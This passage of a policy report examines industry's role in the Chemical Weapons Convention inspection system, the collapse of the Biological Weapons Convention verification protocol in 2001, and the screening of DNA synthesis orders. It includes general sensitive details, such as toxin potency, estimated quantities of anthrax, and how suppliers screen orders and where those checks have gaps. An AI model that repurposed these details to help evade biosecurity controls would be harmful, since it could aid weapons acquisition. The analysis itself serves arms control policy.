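| Other plants | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% |

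At that pace, inspectors would need about five and a half years to visit every Schedule 2 site once, and 32 years to visit all the "other" plants. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. During the pandemic, the number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. It recovered to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024, which was still 41 below the pre-pandemic level.

The treaty also limits how often inspectors can visit any one country's plants. For Schedule 3 and "other" sites combined, the yearly limit is three inspections plus 5 percent of the number of declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can get up to eight inspections a year, and any country with 340 or more can get up to 20. Companies in the largest chemical-producing countries are therefore less likely to be inspected. The OPCW's industry inspections in China reached 500 in 2024,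 according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, an average of about 18 a year since the treaty took effect.

None of the 200 inspections in 2024 left inspectors uncertain about compliance, although 11 raised issues that needed further attention. In 108 cases, inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Because of paperwork mistakes, they also visited three plants that were not subject to inspection. Only six inspections involved sampling and analysis. The system thus mostly checks declarations, and consistent false records would deceive inspectors more easily than the system's formal powers suggest.

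Declarations are often late or inconsistent. According to the OPCW, 68 of the 88 states with facilities or activities to declare for 2023 met the deadline. Of 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that were large enough to declare, 567, or 70 percent, showed discrepancies between the exporting and importing countries' reports. These discrepancies could come from clerical errors or differences in how countries count, but they make it harder to notice a missing shipment.

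### The industry's continuing role

After the negotiations, chemical companies kept in touch with the OPCW through the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA). In 2015 the two organisations set up a Joint Steering Committee and, under it, a Chemical Industry Coordination Group. ICCA describes the industry as a "partner and resource" for governments as well as a target of inspections. Its representatives also helped draft the Hague Ethical Guidelines, voluntary principles for people who work in chemistry.

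In ICCA's *Industry enhances cooperation with OPCW*, René van Sloten of the European industry association Cefic explained that companies had offered technical advice so that declarations and inspections would not be an undue burden. He said they liked the treaty's near-universal membership because competitors in other countries had to follow the same rules. Formal contact with the OPCW also helped ICCA promote Responsible Care, its voluntary safety programme, in emerging economies. ICCA requires its member associations to support the Convention.

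Van Sloten also credits the industry's willingness to open plants "anytime anywhere" with a breakthrough in the treaty negotiations. This overstates the industry's role, since the American manufacturers had attached conditions to their support.

ICCA addresses the yearly conference of states parties and has spoken at review conferences, which governments hold about every five years to examine how the treaty is working. It can speak publicly at these meetings but cannot vote. ICCA also says it is "represented" on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, whose members formally serve as individuals. If an association regards a board member as its representative, governments have reason to ask about the connection, even though a chemist from industry may well give independent advice.

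Companies also help with training. ICCA members host engineers from developing countries for the OPCW's Associate Programme, which teaches them how modern plants work. At first only European firms hosted them, but companies on other continents have since joined. Some firms have let trainee inspectors practise at working plants. The OPCW took on 11 new inspectors in September 2024 for a 12-week course, and Britain supported a mock inspection for them. Training also helps the people who receive inspectors. In 2026 the OPCW and Malaysia ran practical sessions on inspections in Asia (Indian Chemical News, *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness*).

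Chemists also give governments technical advice through the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), the scientific body that sets the rules for naming chemicals. IUPAC held workshops on new science and the treaty in Bergen in 2002, Zagreb in 2007 and Spiez in 2012, each in time to inform the next review conference. This advice came from outside the trade associations, although some of the chemists worked for companies.

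### Where the inspections fall short

The United States was late in applying the treaty to its own companies. Although manufacturers supported the treaty, a national law was still needed to implement it. The initial US declaration was due at the end of May 1997, but Congress did not pass that law until October 1998. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), which set out what companies had to report and required them to admit inspectors, came out on 30 December 1999, more than two and a half years after the declaration was due.

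Under the general inspection rules, a sample that leaves the site must go to at least two OPCW-approved laboratories. The United States bans sending samples abroad, so only approved laboratories inside the country could analyse samples from American plants, and other governments may trust the results less. The ban matters most at Schedule 2 plants and in challenge inspections. At "other" plants, every state already has the right to refuse off-site analysis.

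The treaty's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. A state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. At an undeclared site, the host can spend days negotiating the perimeter but must let inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. At a declared chemical plant, inspectors should reach the perimeter within 24 hours.

No state party has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the US president's power to block one remains untested. A government that requested one would be publicly accusing another, possibly based on intelligence it wants to protect, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. The OPCW's staff can't request one. In his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), Fernando Arias, then Director-General, told governments that only they could take decisive action on credible allegations of chemical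 weapons use. In March 2026 he said the same about allegations from Sudan's civil war.

Newer ways of making chemicals are another gap. The rules for "other" plants cover organic chemicals "produced by synthesis", and states disagree about whether that includes production by microbes or enzymes. Two plants could make 500 tonnes of the same chemical, one in a conventional reactor and the other by fermentation, and only the first might have to report. States were still discussing these processes in 2024, along with highly active drug ingredients. Limits set by weight can miss these ingredients, because a factory can make a very potent drug in quantities far below 200 tonnes.

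Epibatidine is a frog toxin that chemists can also make in a laboratory, and a very small amount may be enough to kill. Drug researchers once studied it as a painkiller but gave up because the gap between a useful dose and a dangerous one was too small. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that someone had used it to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Arias said that using any toxic chemical to kill people breaks the Convention, however the chemical was made. The treaty therefore bans such a poisoning, but routine inspections of large plants are unlikely to prevent one that requires so little of the toxin.

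Critics also say the industry does too little to keep chemicals away from terrorists and other non-state actors. A single attack may require far less of a chemical than companies have to declare, so prevention depends more on guarding stores and checking customers than on declarations. ICCA responded to terrorism by adding a security code to Responsible Care. Companies can implement such a code faster than states can amend a treaty, but OPCW inspectors do not check whether they follow it. According to the OPCW (2026), its working group on terrorism is the main forum where states and international experts discuss the problem.

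### The OPCW's work on AI

In 2024 the OPCW launched an AI research challenge and held a conference with Morocco in Rabat on how AI could help carry out the treaty. Its Executive Council made emerging technologies a standing item on its agenda. That December, Arias set up a temporary working group on AI under the Scientific Advisory Board.

Companies took part in at least one of the meetings that followed, a four-day workshop on AI and the safe management of chemicals that the OPCW and the Chinese government held in Shanghai in June 2025. CBW Magazine (2025) lists senior policymakers, scientists and industry representatives among the participants. The industry representatives may have come from chemical firms, AI developers or both. This matters because a chemical manufacturer can explain how AI is changing its plants, but probably knows less than a developer about what a user who wants to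 make a poison could learn from a general-purpose model.

The inspection system does not cover AI developers unless they also handle chemicals. Firms must report based on the amount of a chemical they handle, so a firm that only trains a model to predict which molecules are toxic has nothing to declare, and inspectors have no routine reason to visit it. National laws against helping anyone make chemical weapons still apply to the firm, but they do not require it to test its model or report the results to the OPCW.

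In *Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, campaigners Kiyaei and Roul (2025) called on the OPCW's yearly conference of states parties to take "proactive measures" against threats from AI. Emad Kiyaei spoke for AiXist, a consortium concerned with existential risks from AI, and Animesh Roul spoke for a research institute in New Delhi.

The working group's report was on the OPCW's website by March 2026, although neither the Scientific Advisory Board had yet adopted it nor Arias endorsed it. It covers automated and remotely operated laboratories, predicting molecules' properties, data reliability, simulation and training, and AI governance. Arias wanted governments to use it as a basis for further discussion. His successor, Sabrina Dallafior, opened the next annual conference in The Hague in November 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's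 *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

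## Drug companies and the failed inspection protocol for biological weapons

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol, an additional agreement that would have set up inspections under the treaty. American drug companies accepted some of the proposed inspections and opposed others. In July 2001 the US government rejected the entire draft, and the talks collapsed. The government's objections went much further than those of the companies, although critics blamed the companies for the collapse.

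### Ten years of talks

Two large violations strengthened the case for inspectors. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme, which according to defectors had employed more than 65,000 people. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons. Both countries had hidden the work behind apparently legitimate commercial activity, according to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Negotiators therefore had a reason to look at commercial plants, even though very few plants had anything to do with weapons.

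The states parties began in 1991 with a feasibility study by government experts, known as VEREX. In four meetings during 1992 and 1993, the experts assessed 21 possible measures, including declarations and on-site inspections. They considered what each would reveal, whether it could distinguish banned from permitted work, what it would cost and how it would affect commercial secrets. A special conference in September 1994 concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the treaty. It set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all states parties, to negotiate a binding agreement. In *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol*, Dando points out that the group's mandate already required it to protect "sensitive commercial proprietary information" and avoid harming industrial development.

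More than 50 states took part in the negotiations. In 1997 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, combined their working papers into a single draft, with every disputed phrase in brackets. By November 1998 the draft had 3,200 bracketed passages. Tóth eventually wrote compromises for them himself, and in spring 2001 he replaced a 343-page draft with a clean text of 218 pages.

### Declarations, visits and investigations

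The draft protocol would have required each state to declare the sites best suited to making biological weapons. The July 1998 version, which Dando examined for its effects on industry, listed vaccine plants, laboratories with the highest level of containment, and sites working with certain dangerous microbes. It also covered some plants with large fermenters, the tanks in which companies grow microbes, but exempted those that made only products such as food, drink or detergent. Dando estimated that states would declare 1,600 to 3,200 sites worldwide, assuming an average of 10 to 20 per country. By comparison, states have declared more than 5,500 chemical facilities to the OPCW.

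Inspectors would also have made visits that implied no accusation. They would have chosen some declared sites at random for "transparency visits", to encourage accurate declarations. If a state's answers did not resolve a question about its declaration, they would have made a "clarification visit". Under the 2001 text, a team of four inspectors would have had two days for a visit.

Random visits would have been rare. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, reports that Sweden proposed 50 a year worldwide. If Dando's estimate of the number of sites was right, each site would have been visited on average once every 32 to 64 years.

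The third measure was an investigation on suspicion, the protocol's version of a challenge inspection. A state could have requested one at a declared or undeclared site, or in an area with an unusual outbreak of disease. Governments disagreed about how to stop frivolous requests. Some wanted an investigation to go ahead unless the new organisation's executive council voted to block it. The United States wanted a simple majority of the council to approve it first, which would have meant 21 votes on a council of 40. American drug companies wanted three-quarters, or 30 votes.

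### What the drug makers wanted and feared

The main group speaking for industry was the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), whose members develop more than 90 percent of the new medicines used around the world. In May 1996 its executive committee endorsed the aims of the Biological Weapons Convention and agreed that a protocol could help. PhRMA accepted declarations and challenge investigations but opposed all other visits. It wanted managed access, the rules for shielding unrelated secrets, to apply whenever inspectors entered a plant, and the company to make the final decision on what was secret.

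Woollett (1998), in *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests in the Negotiation*, listed PhRMA's main worries as lost trade secrets, damaged reputations and expensive new rules. A US law of 1999 recognised that a single bacterial strain can represent much of a company's investment, and that losing one during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. According to Tucker, the DNA sequences in the engineered microbe that produces human insulin were valued at more than $1 billion. A competitor that obtained a few living cells could grow more of them, so losing even those few might give away years of work.

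The draft limited this danger by letting inspectors on a visit ask for samples only as a last resort. But companies also worried about what a trained visitor might learn just by looking. The size of a plant's tanks can indicate how much of a drug the company expects to sell, and the layout of the equipment can show how the company keeps costs down.

A company's reputation was harder to protect, because if newspapers reported that weapons inspectors had been to its vaccine plant, readers might not care whether the visit was random. PhRMA and two other associations, representing biotechnology and animal medicine companies, called clarification visits a "low-hurdle challenge inspection" in a letter to the Clinton administration in July 1998. Seachrist reports that they had received no reply six weeks later, when American negotiators proposed these visits to the Ad Hoc Group anyway.

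The associations also argued that announced visits would catch nobody, because a violator could flush the tanks with bleach before the inspectors arrived. They added that if any discrepancy could lead to a visit, companies would have a reason to declare as little as possible. Some proposals would have required a plant to report its exact number of fermenters, but an industry representative said it was impossible to guarantee an exact count on any given day.

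In February 1994, Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States. The State Department handled the visit poorly, which made the drug industry more wary of foreign inspectors.

### Where industry and arms controllers agreed

In August 2000, people from PhRMA and its member companies published a joint paper with members of the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for a strong protocol. In *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues agreed on annual declarations, challenge investigations and managed access during every on-site activity, but disagreed about visits that were not prompted by an accusation. The scientists considered these visits essential, while the industry thought their value did not justify the risk to companies' secrets and reputations.

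The two sides then agreed on what an American law to carry out the protocol should contain:

- The protocol and the law should define managed access clearly, including its limits and the duties that come with it.
- At private sites, the site manager should decide what inspectors may see.
- Owners should help prepare declarations about their plants, and both the company and the government should approve them before submission.
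- The government should announce the names of proposed inspectors and consider companies' objections to them.
- Inspectors should sign confidentiality agreements based on the definitions companies already use with each other.

The joint proposal would have let site managers decide what information to shield, a significant change from the chemical treaty, which gives that right to the state. If inspectors had asked for a full catalogue of a company's strains, the manager could have refused and offered production records instead, without first persuading a government official that the catalogue was valuable. Klotz and colleagues argued that managers knew best what was confidential and what else might satisfy the inspectors. They added that this arrangement would fit the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches.

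It would also have divided responsibility awkwardly. The manager would have made the decision, but the United States would have had to answer for it abroad, because the draft required the inspected state to make every reasonable effort to resolve inspectors' questions. The paper did make managers' decisions subject to constitutional and national security requirements, which left the government some room to step in.

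PhRMA had asked for company control over secrets since 1996, and the scientists now supported that demand. PhRMA did not compromise on visits in return. Still, the paper narrowed the disagreement between the industry and some of the protocol's strongest supporters to one main dispute. Less than a year later, the US government rejected the whole protocol.

### The American rejection

When the Ad Hoc Group met in July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states wanted Tóth's text as the basis for a final agreement. On 25 July, India's ambassador, Rakesh Sood, told the meeting he was confident that it could conclude a protocol (*Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood*, 2001). The same day, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (International Information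 Programs, 2001) lists the reasons in full.

Mahley spent most of the speech on detection. He said that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of sites capable of weapons work, and that they changed too often for anyone to keep a complete list. He argued that states would declare an almost random selection of such sites, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons. He considered the chemical treaty a poor model because chemical weapons ingredients come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, while almost any sizeable biological site could be diverted to weapons work.

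Mahley also said that the protocol would endanger trade secrets and American research on defences against biological weapons. A company that used the safeguards might look as if it had something to hide. Other objections had little to do with companies' secrets. Some states wanted to abolish the export controls coordinated by the Australia Group, but the United States refused to give them up. Mahley also doubted that the Senate would approve the text.

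The other governments decided not to finish the agreement without the United States, as Rissanen (2001) reports in *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward*. The Ad Hoc Group broke up in August without agreeing on even a final report, according to the Acronym Institute (2001).

The treaty's review conference opened in November 2001, weeks after someone had posted anthrax to American politicians and news organisations. Less than two hours before the conference was due to end on 7 December, the United States proposed terminating the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The 91 states present suspended the meeting for a year to avoid outright failure (Rissanen, 2002, *Left in Limbo*). When they returned in November 2002, they settled for annual meetings on narrower subjects.

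### Did the drug industry kill the protocol?

James Leonard, a retired ambassador who had helped negotiate the original treaty, told a briefing for members of Congress that the drug industry had "almost certainly played a larger role" than the military (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). But he reached this view partly by elimination, because he found it hard to believe that the military had opposed the inspections so strongly. Henry Waxman, the Democratic congressman who hosted the briefing, also blamed the industry and was a critic of the Bush administration.

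In International Information Programs' *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley called it "incorrect" to say that drug industry lobbying had decided the matter, though he acknowledged that the cost to the industry was "a component". A government negotiator would probably have said this whether or not it was true. The positions of PhRMA and the United States are better evidence. PhRMA accepted declarations and challenge investigations, so a government acting only for PhRMA could have demanded an agreement without the other visits. Instead, the United States refused to amend the text at all.

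Parts of the US government also wanted light inspections, for their own reasons. Tucker describes a deadlock in Washington that lasted for the first three years of the talks. The departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce wanted to exclude random visits, partly to protect biodefence and other sensitive military work, while White House security staff wanted stronger inspections. PhRMA sided with the departments. In January 1998, Clinton's cabinet members agreed on a compromise that ruled out random visits but accepted clarification visits, which PhRMA opposed.

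The United States had the most extensive biodefence programme that any participant had described. Some of its work would have been hard to explain to inspectors. According to CSIS, the *New York Times* revealed in September 2001 that American defence researchers had built a small bomb designed to spread biological agents. The government said the bomb was only for defensive research. A former US arms control official said that other countries would suspect a violation.

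American doubts about detecting violations also predated the Bush administration. Mahley said the United States had maintained since 1991 that nobody could verify compliance with the treaty by the American definition of verification. Two weeks before the United States rejected the protocol, Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, told Congress that the treaty was "inherently difficult to verify" and that catching cheats required national intelligence (International Information Programs, 2001).

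Supporters of the protocol thought this was the wrong test, because a visit that found nothing could still have been worthwhile. Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, told Waxman's briefing that nobody had expected inspectors to find a weapons programme. The aim was to make legal plants a risky place to hide one. A government that wanted to cheat would then have to build a separate secret site, which would give it more to conceal and more people who might talk.

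In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001), Pearson, Dando and Sims argued that the United States should have compared the protocol with the existing treaty, which had no inspections. They also noted that the United States had submitted only 16 of more than 450 working papers, while Britain had submitted 44 and South Africa 78. In July 1998 the United States had joined 28 other states in calling for declarations, visits and investigations, so it is hard to believe that American officials had always considered the approach hopeless, although they may have expected a version they liked better.

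Some people who cared about inspections did not want to save the draft. Smithson (2002), an arms control specialist at the Stimson Center in Washington, supported its rejection after consulting 35 experts from industry, universities and other fields. They thought the inspection teams were too small and the visits too short to tell honest companies from dishonest ones. Steven Projan of the drug company Wyeth-Ayerst said that four inspectors could not check all the bathrooms at his facility in two days.

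The industry may have done the most damage by helping to weaken the protocol. PhRMA and several government departments had pushed for lighter inspections, and Pearson and colleagues say that the United States often asked for weaker provisions. The United States then rejected the protocol partly because it was weak. Cuba made the same complaint at the review conference.

Other countries' behaviour is another reason not to give the industry all the blame. Britain and the rest of the European Union also had large drug companies, some with American operations, but their governments supported the text. Japan had opposed random visits, and Russia had resisted intrusive inspections in general. China, Iran and Pakistan had resisted the move from the bracketed draft to Tóth's compromise, although they called for the talks to resume after the United States walked away. The protocol might therefore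 have run into trouble even with American support. But the US government stopped it, and the available evidence suggests that the drug industry influenced this decision without controlling it.

### The missing trials and the CSIS plan

Much of this argument was about what inspectors would see in a real drug plant, which trial inspections could have tested. Chemical companies had hosted such trials while diplomats were still writing the chemical weapons treaty. In November 1999, Congress passed a law requiring the US government to hold similar trials for the biological protocol at companies, government sites and universities, and then to analyse the benefits and risks.

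Smithson told the Senate in February 2002 that no trials had taken place at industry sites, although PhRMA had long ago offered expert help. CSIS found in November 2004 that both the Clinton and Bush administrations had ignored the law. The United States had therefore rejected the protocol without the field evidence that Congress had asked for.

CSIS brought together 14 people with industry experience to plan the missing trials. Most came from drug and biotechnology companies, and two had been weapons inspectors in Iraq. The group also included Will Carpenter, the former Monsanto executive from the chemical treaty talks. Carpenter thought monitoring a biological treaty might be 100 to 1,000 times as difficult as monitoring a nuclear one, compared with 10 to 100 times for a chemical treaty. The group still disputed the common claim that biological inspections could not work.

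Its proposal for ordinary inspections differed sharply from the 2001 draft:

| | 2001 draft protocol | CSIS group's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Information declared in advance | Extensive | Minimal |
| Inspectors | 4 | 6 to 8 |
| Notice | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Time on site | 2 days | About 5 days, or longer if needed |
| First tour | 2 hours | At least 1 day |
| Samples | Last resort | Final product, with others as a last resort |

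The draft would have given inspectors a combined eight working days, while the CSIS plan would have given them 30 to 40. The industry veterans wanted a much more thorough visit than the one PhRMA had opposed. They worried that a short inspection would end with a report saying that a plant could make weapons and that inspectors could not tell whether it did. Such a report might be worse for a company worried about its reputation than five days of questions.

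In a trial, the inspectors would first study public sources such as patents and staff publications to work out what the plant should look like. On site, they would look for anything that made no scientific or commercial sense, such as unusually strict containment for a harmless product. They would tour the buildings, examine the strain collection and take a sample of the final product. They would then go through the plant's records and interview staff to help verify them. The company could black out confidential data unrelated to the treaty, and every inspector would have to sign the company's confidentiality agreement.

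The group also had to decide which development laboratories to inspect, since the treaty does not ban research. It chose those that grew a total of at least 10 trillion cells of a listed pathogen or a close relative. Bacteria can reach about a billion cells per millilitre, so this is roughly what a 10-litre fermenter can hold. Counting the total would stop a laboratory from avoiding inspection by growing many 9-litre batches.

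The plan showed that people who knew the industry could imagine a workable inspection. The group wanted trials to test whether it would work in practice, starting with simple cases and moving on to harder ones. An independent ombudsman and an observer from the host company would each have written an evaluation. If the trials succeeded, the group wanted international negotiations to restart quickly.

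### Why chemical and drug companies behaved differently

PhRMA argued that drug companies had more to lose from a leak than makers of ordinary bulk chemicals, because drugs depended on far more valuable secrets. The concern was reasonable, but chemical companies had once made similar predictions. Waxman told the 2001 briefing that, according to the US General Accounting Office, those companies had protected their secrets, avoided bad publicity and kept costs down under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on the biological talks in the Clinton White House, said the protocol contained even more protections than the convention.

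Misuse was also easier to detect in chemistry. A militarily useful stock of mustard gas or sarin takes tonnes of material and a large plant, so chemical inspectors could look for quantities and equipment that were hard to explain. Tucker estimated that a few kilograms of dried anthrax could be enough for a weapon, and that a 50-litre fermenter could produce a deadly arsenal within weeks. Drug companies could therefore plausibly say that visits would burden them and still miss the real violators. They also do not seem to have faced pressure comparable to what the chemical industry faced after its scandals over Iraq and Libya.

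Drug companies had less to gain from biological weapons inspections than from the regulatory inspections they already accepted. They needed their regulator's approval to sell medicines, while a weapons inspector could offer only a clean report. Still, their experience with regulators should have made weapons inspections easier to accept. Drug plants already admitted inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration, and the CSIS group found 16 similarities between those inspections and its own plan. It thought a treaty trial would be more burdensome in only two ways, the size of the visiting party and possibly the length of the visit.

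The government also consulted the two industries differently. American negotiators invited advice from the Chemical Manufacturers Association in 1978, nine years before its board endorsed a treaty. Tucker reports that the White House did not consult PhRMA while preparing its January 1998 proposals, even though PhRMA had asked for a policy that would protect its members. This damaged trust, but it can't explain why PhRMA opposed routine visits, because it had already taken that position in 1996. Earlier consultation might have led to trial inspections, which could have shown whether PhRMA's fears were justified.

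The Chemical Weapons Convention restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave companies a commercial reason to support it. The Biological Weapons Convention had no such penalty. India proposed restricting biological trade only with countries outside the protocol, but Western governments opposed this because it would have replaced their own export controls. American drug companies could therefore oppose inspection visits without much fear of losing customers abroad.

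## Biotechnology companies, the Biological Weapons Convention and gene synthesis screening

After the inspection talks collapsed in 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) kept meeting but created no new duties for companies. From 2009, companies that make DNA to order began checking their customers and orders under rules they wrote themselves. By late 2026, governments were still negotiating how to resume work on verification, and the European Commission had proposed making DNA screening compulsory.

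### Companies at BWC meetings since 2002

The annual meetings that began in 2003 took up a few subjects at a time, such as national laws, laboratory security and codes of conduct for scientists. Delegates exchanged advice but could not adopt binding measures. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the 2016 review conference could not agree on what the meetings should discuss over the following years and left the decision to the 2017 annual meeting.

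Few companies attended BWC meetings, and those that did came mostly by informal routes. Chairs of some expert meetings invited scientists and industry representatives as "guests of the meeting", who could speak in open sessions. A government could also put a company scientist on its delegation, and a trade association could register as a non-governmental organisation. No biotechnology association has a relationship with the BWC like the one between the ICCA and the OPCW, partly because the BWC has no permanent organisation.

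Companies are now easiest to find at side events, which organisers hold before the day's negotiations or over lunch. UNODA listed 12 of them for the working group's August 2026 session and named company speakers at two. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank, brought in speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory to explain what current AI models can do in biology. Their 45-minute event ended 15 minutes before negotiations began. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held a panel on the biotechnology industry, but only one of its four speakers came from a company, the equipment maker Sartorius, and she represented BioPhorum, an industry network. In February, the only side event on UNODA's page was a US State Department panel of industry experts on AI.

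Companies have little reason to do more. A chemical manufacturer that ignores the OPCW may misread a rule that inspectors will later apply to its plant, but a vaccine maker takes no such risk by ignoring the BWC. Many of the hardest arguments are also between governments, such as over when one country may refuse another an export licence. And observers can't follow much of the drafting. In August 2026 delegates spent most of two days in small closed meetings, and CBW Events reports that even some governments had too few people to cover them all.

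### The working group set up in 2022

The 2022 review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention and gave it 15 days of meetings a year until 2026. The group covers seven subjects, including verification, science and national laws. It decides by consensus and has to report to the next review conference, in 2027.

By December 2025 delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report. In August 2026 the support unit calculated that they had accepted 93.5 percent of it, in formal sessions or informal talks. A deal was further away than that figure suggests, because the remaining text covered some of the most divisive questions, including export restrictions and whether annual meetings could take decisions. All of the agreed text was also provisional, so no government is bound by any of it if the report as a whole fails.

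CBW Events described a "clear consensus" among delegates in February 2026 that the 2027 review conference should set up another working group, open to all states parties, to address compliance and verification. Governments disagreed about its task. The United States wanted it to concentrate on the treaty's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Others wanted verification to cover more of the treaty, in some cases including the article on sharing technology. Governments also disagreed about whether every verification measure had to be legally binding.

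Under the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (October 2025), the proposed group would consider compulsory declarations, on-site and off-site inspections, and a possible permanent organisation. It would have to respect intellectual property, and any plan for investigating suspected violations would have to protect "confidential proprietary rights". The group would report to the review conference after next, which CBW Events expects in 2032, so inspections of biotechnology plants are at least several years away.

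The October draft also encouraged governments to test verification measures "in close cooperation with the relevant industries" and send the results to the new group. The United States had skipped such trials during the protocol talks. But the clause was voluntary and provided no funding, so any trial would depend on a willing government and a willing company. The group has revised the draft several times since.

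### Company scientists and company money

The working group made more progress on a science advisory mechanism, which would tell governments about developments that might help or threaten the treaty. Under the October 2025 draft, each state party could name one expert to a large Review Group. A Reporting Committee of 25 would then study the same topics and write findings and recommendations. The draft listed "biological industry companies" among the places its members might work, along with universities, research institutes and defence organisations. Temporary groups of up to 15 people could invite further experts from industry.

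An employee of a DNA supplier could therefore help advise governments on DNA screening. Under the draft, members had to tell the chair about any conflict of interest, and the chair had to tell the other members. The chair could then ask the person to withdraw from the matter, but did not have to. Since the meetings would be closed, outsiders would have trouble judging whether the chair had decided correctly.

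In August 2026 delegates debated how often the experts should report. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, the British delegate objected that holding five annual reports for a review conference would undermine the advice. Russia and Cuba opposed a separate report to the annual meeting. Later that week delegates agreed that the Review Group would report to states parties every year and give each review conference a five-year compilation.

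National science academies had already tried the two-level design, with an online meeting open to a broad group in November 2023 and a smaller meeting in Trieste in 2024. The Trieste meeting had 38 participants from 32 countries, according to IAP (2024), the academies' global network. The diplomats had less experience. CBW Events noted in February 2026 that few of those who had learned how science advice works before the 2022 conference were still attending, because foreign ministries had moved the others to new posts.

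Companies might also gain influence by contributing money. The October draft would have let businesses contribute to a voluntary fund for international cooperation. A company that provided at least 20 percent of the fund's target, or $1 million if the target were $5 million, could send an observer to the group overseeing the fund, with the right to speak and submit papers. Governments and international organisations would qualify at 10 percent. Some delegates thought this gave donors too much influence, while others feared that donors would not contribute without it. Russia objected to observers speaking at all. If the American objection to outside money prevailed, companies could not contribute to the fund.

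The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still lacked a permanent scientific body and a way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that "the whole process risks imploding" without an agreement. CBW Events doubted that many governments would pay for another four years of talks.

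### How a company screens a DNA order

A biologist who needs a gene can send a supplier the sequence as a computer file and receive the DNA by post, rather than extracting it from a living organism. This is routine in vaccine and drug research, but someone might also obtain part of a dangerous microbe this way without handling a sample. In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* had a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London home.

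Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene 1,500 letters long for vaccine research. The supplier's software compares the sequence with databases of genes from controlled pathogens and toxins. It also checks the protein the DNA would produce, because different DNA sequences can code for the same protein. A match may be only weak evidence of danger, since dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives.

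The supplier also checks whether the customer's laboratory exists, whether the delivery address belongs to it, and whether the customer is on a government sanctions list. A well-known university will usually pass quickly, while a new company with no website may have to provide more information about itself.

If the software flags the order, a biologist at the supplier looks at what the gene does. They may ask the laboratory what it needs the DNA for and whether the university's safety committee has approved the work. Some orders also need a permit or an export licence. The company ships the DNA if the answers make sense and can refuse if they don't. US government guidance advises suppliers to contact the FBI about suspicious orders. But other suppliers may never hear about the refusal, so the customer can try again elsewhere.

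### From an industry agreement to national rules

Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 and adopted a common screening protocol. Members agree to screen sequences and customers, have experts review doubtful orders, and keep records for eight years. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80 percent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. A separate association of mainly German companies also adopted its own code in 2009.

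The industry nearly chose a weaker standard. Erika Check Hayden reported in *Nature* in 2009 that two large suppliers had proposed a faster, automated check against a fixed list, while competitors argued that human experts had to examine the matches. Human review is slower and costs more, but the consortium, which both suppliers helped found, included it in its protocol.

In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2, a standard for companies that make genes and longer pieces of DNA. Most of it concerns quality, but it also includes requirements for biosecurity screening. A university can require the standard in a purchasing contract instead of judging each supplier's methods itself, and an auditor can check whether a supplier meets it. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

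The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, tries to make screening easier for companies that can't afford to develop their own system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, helped create IBBIS, which began work in 2024. Suppliers can use its open-source software, the Common Mechanism, as a basis for screening orders. UNIDIR (2026) reports that this software and IBBIS's map of DNA synthesis together cover more than fifty regulatory frameworks. A supplier that sells abroad may have to deal with several of them.

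Governments began with voluntary guidance, which the United States published in 2010 and Britain in 2024. That year the White House also required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. The rule did not directly bind suppliers, but those that wanted this business had to comply. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In early 2026 American senators introduced a bill that would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules.

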